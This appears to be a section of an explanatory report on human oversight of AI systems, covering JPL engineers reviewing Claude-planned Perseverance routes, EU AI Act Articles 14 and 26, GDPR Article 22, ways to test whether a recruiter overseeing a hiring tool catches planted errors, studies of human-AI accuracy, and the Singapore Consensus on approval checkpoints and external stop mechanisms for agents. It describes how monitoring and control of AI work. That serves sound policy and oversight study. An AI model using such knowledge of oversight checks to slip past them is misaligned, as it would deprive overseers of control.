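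Anthropic, which sells Claude, says the engineers estimate that using the model this way will halve route-planning time. This is an estimate, not a measured result, but JPL has good reason to want to save time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

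The engineers were still in the loop because the rover could not use the route until they sent it, but they now checked routes instead of drawing them, much as a developer reviews a coding agent's changes. They were better placed to do this than someone who must approve a command every few seconds, because they could simulate the whole drive and had pictures the model had not seen. If the model gets those pictures too, the engineers will have to rely more on their own judgement of the terrain to find its mistakes, and they will get less practice at that if they no longer plan routes.

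## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

JPL chose to have engineers check the AI-planned route for Perseverance, but a European Union law will soon make human oversight compulsory for many AI systems. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems such as Patriot, and its high-risk list does not include ordinary coding agents.

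These requirements do not apply yet, so no regulator has had to decide whether a company's oversight meets them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028.

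### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the user organisation to put in place, or both.

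Suppose a company receives 1,000 job applications. A program scores each one from 0 to 100 and rejects those below a cut-off unless a recruiter intervenes. Article 14 lists five things the system must enable its overseer to do:

| The overseer must be able to | With the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | The recruiter knows that it often misreads foreign qualifications, and notices if rejections suddenly double |
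| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter does not treat a low score as proof of a weak applicant |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | The recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter pauses the tool before it sends any rejections, and the applications wait for a person |

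These are mostly supervisory abilities. The article qualifies them with "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum for the time spent on each decision or the share of errors the overseer must catch. It also requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a recruiter who is aware of the bias can still follow a wrong score.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The user organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either person can block action. Separate checks matter because a second checker who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match may simply agree.

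The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police use the software to search recorded footage, Article 26 still bars them from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based on its output alone.

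### What the user organisation must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses a system under its own authority a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which for the company with the hiring tool include:

- assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the tool works;
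- making sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keeping the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- telling applicants that it is using the tool on them.

If the company has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

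The requirement for authority and support addresses a failure that good software can't prevent, such as a manager who complains whenever a recruiter uses the override button. However, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and doesn't say how many applications one recruiter may oversee. A company could assign a trained person to the job and give them five seconds for each application.

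### How GDPR Article 22 differs

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

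Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right, while Article 14 of the AI Act places a duty on the system's maker. Baum and Laux argue that the natural reading of Article 22 calls for a person in the loop, since a decision with a human step is no longer "solely" automated. They read Article 14 as calling for someone on the loop who is prepared to step in. On this reading, a well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 may protect applicants better than a recruiter who clicks "reject" whenever the tool suggests it.

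Article 22 is somewhat stronger in practice than its wording suggests. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's version of the law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, an employer might not escape Article 22 by having a recruiter sign off on scores that already determine the result.

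The article may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of digital law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft circulated among national governments appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position on the data protection rules, which they must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

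### Why a sign-off is not enough

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system, and to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A recruiter who must approve every rejection does not meet this definition if they click "approve" 1,000 times without reading.

Baum and Laux go further and claim that oversight is always a role on the loop. A recruiter who carefully reads every application before approving a rejection does reduce the risk, but Baum and Laux would say that this recruiter has two roles, one as a necessary step in the decision and another as a check on the tool. The distinction is useful because the roles need different evidence. A log of 1,000 approvals proves that the approval step exists, but doesn't show whether the recruiter would have caught a mistake.

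Combining the roles also creates a conflict of interest. A recruiter who has to fill a post by Friday benefits from accepting the tool's shortlist, and would have to read more applications after admitting that the tool is unreliable. But the recruiter is sometimes the only person who knows the job well enough to spot a mistake.

Baum and Laux suggest that an independent reviewer examine the overall pattern of decisions and that someone else check whether the company follows the law. They accept that this reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A small firm without enough suitable people could instead compare a sample of its decisions with those of an outside recruiter.

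### Testing the overseer of a hiring tool

An override button, a training certificate, a low number of complaints and a low override rate are all weak evidence of effective oversight.

A better test is to plant known errors among ordinary applications, as Anthropic did with its testers' permission prompts. The hiring company could lower the scores of some clearly qualified people and see how many the recruiter restores. It would need to plant enough errors to estimate the recruiter's detection rate precisely. If the recruiter catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%, but if the recruiter catches 40 of 50, it narrows to about 66% to 90%.

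The test must also count correct decisions that the recruiter makes worse. Suppose the tool gets 100 of the 1,000 applications wrong. The recruiter corrects 40 of these errors but also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new ones. The final result has 105 errors, five more than the tool made alone. In general, the recruiter reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

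Here e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the recruiter corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the recruiter wrongly changes. With e = 10% and f = 5%, d must be above 45%.

A more accurate tool is harder to oversee. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 applications. A recruiter who catches all 20 but wrongly changes 5% of the other 980 decisions adds 49 errors, making the overall result worse. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a company might reasonably accept several unnecessary interviews to avoid one discriminatory rejection.

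The company would also need evidence on these points:

- **What the recruiter sees.** Someone who reads only the shortlist can't find good applicants whom the tool rejected, so the test has to include rejections.
- **Independent judgement.** On some applications, the recruiter should record a decision before seeing the score. If their decisions move towards wrong scores once they see them, the tool is influencing them too much.
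- **Patterns.** One rejection of a parent who took a career break may look reasonable. Only the totals can show that the tool rejects such parents twice as often as similar applicants.
- **Consequences.** Someone should check that an override really puts the applicant back in the process, and run a drill to confirm that the stop button works before rejection emails go out.

All of these tests depend on defining an error. If managers disagree about whether a career break should count against someone, nobody can say whether the recruiter was right to override the score. The law doesn't set a pass mark either, and Baum and Laux note that nobody has an objective measure of when a system is "safe enough".

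### Whether people improve on the machine

Experiments suggest that adding a person often makes the result worse than the machine's alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone.

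When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to beat either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

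Most of these experiments used much weaker AI than today's, so more of the comparisons may now fall into the second group. Later studies partly support this. In the randomised trial reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), 92 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

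In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), language models given the full details of medical scenarios identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Some of the difference arose because users left details out of their conversations with the models or did not pick up the right suggestion.

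Both studies tested models that newer ones now outperform. But in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with coding agents, people also added almost nothing to the automatic check.

These results are a warning for Article 14, but they don't show that oversight is useless. Most of the pooled experiments measured average accuracy when a person used the AI's advice to decide. An overseer might lower average accuracy slightly and still be worth having if they prevent one disastrous failure. They may also have information the machine lacks, such as a change in the job since the company advertised it.

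### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that relying on them anyway gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official may take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

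One reply is that the AI Act does not rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain despite those requirements. This partly answers the criticism, since a provider can't legally use a human overseer to excuse a badly built system. The reply is much weaker if regulators find the other requirements hard to check and accept the overseer as reassurance.

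Another reply is that people are sometimes good overseers. JPL's route checkers and the radiologists in the German screening study had expertise, time and their own view of the evidence. A recruiter with hundreds of applications to check in an afternoon may have none of these, so the examples support well-designed oversight more than they support human oversight in general.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose removing people, which defenders of oversight also point out would leave an applicant with nobody to appeal to. The tests described above could supply some of the evidence he wants. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify such tests, so much will depend on what standards bodies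 and regulators ask for.

### Three months of reviewing an AI assistant

Even a capable overseer may stop trying if the work seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, including Baum (2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors supervised asynchronously, reviewing answers the students had already read.

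The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them.

In week 9 the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. They also added five features to the tutors' screen:

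| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Popular, because tutors could pick more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Popular, and created a sense of community |
| Feedback on the tutors' own comments | Useful, but too rare |
| Messages to students | Made interventions more direct, but students could not reply |
| A list of conversations saved for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to ask colleagues for advice |

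Seven of the eight tutors then rated their sense of competence higher than before. But they still doubted that their reviews mattered, and all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people, perhaps because the new page made them notice what was missing.

Tutors also gave contradictory comments because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. One noticed that they had objected to a behaviour in one chat and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show overseers where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to set the standard. Some tutors enjoyed the educational side of reviewing, but the researchers see a risk in expanding it, because overseers who learn from the assistant may become less able to judge it independently.

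The study was small, and the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks. It examined how they experienced the work and didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. But it followed people in a real job, and its main lesson also applies to the hiring tool. A recruiter who keeps reporting the same fault and never sees it fixed has little reason to keep looking for faults.

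### Oversight of AI agents

The tutors reviewed a sample because nobody could have read all 2,493 interactions as they happened. AI agents create the same problem on a larger scale. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a non-binding document by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

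Suppose the hiring tool becomes an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and books interviews. The Consensus describes four forms of oversight, which the company could use like this:

- **Approval checkpoints:** the agent waits for a recruiter before it sends rejections or changes the selection criteria.
- **Monitoring:** a recruiter watches the agent's progress and can redirect it or stop it.
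- **Batch review:** a recruiter examines the day's decisions together, preferably before they take effect.
- **AI-assisted oversight:** a second program looks for unusual behaviour and alerts a recruiter.

Singapore's framework for agents, which the Consensus cites, suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. The Consensus adds that the stop mechanism should run outside the agent's control, and that operators should be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as halt them. Some actions can't be reversed. A recruiter can cancel an interview that the agent booked, but can't undo a rejection email that an applicant has already read.

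This approach is compatible with Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve each output. The Consensus also favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That would save attention for riskier cases, but a good record on office jobs is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle applications for nurses. Its overseers would also have seen fewer failures by then and might be slower to recognise one, so the company would need to keep testing them as well as the agent.
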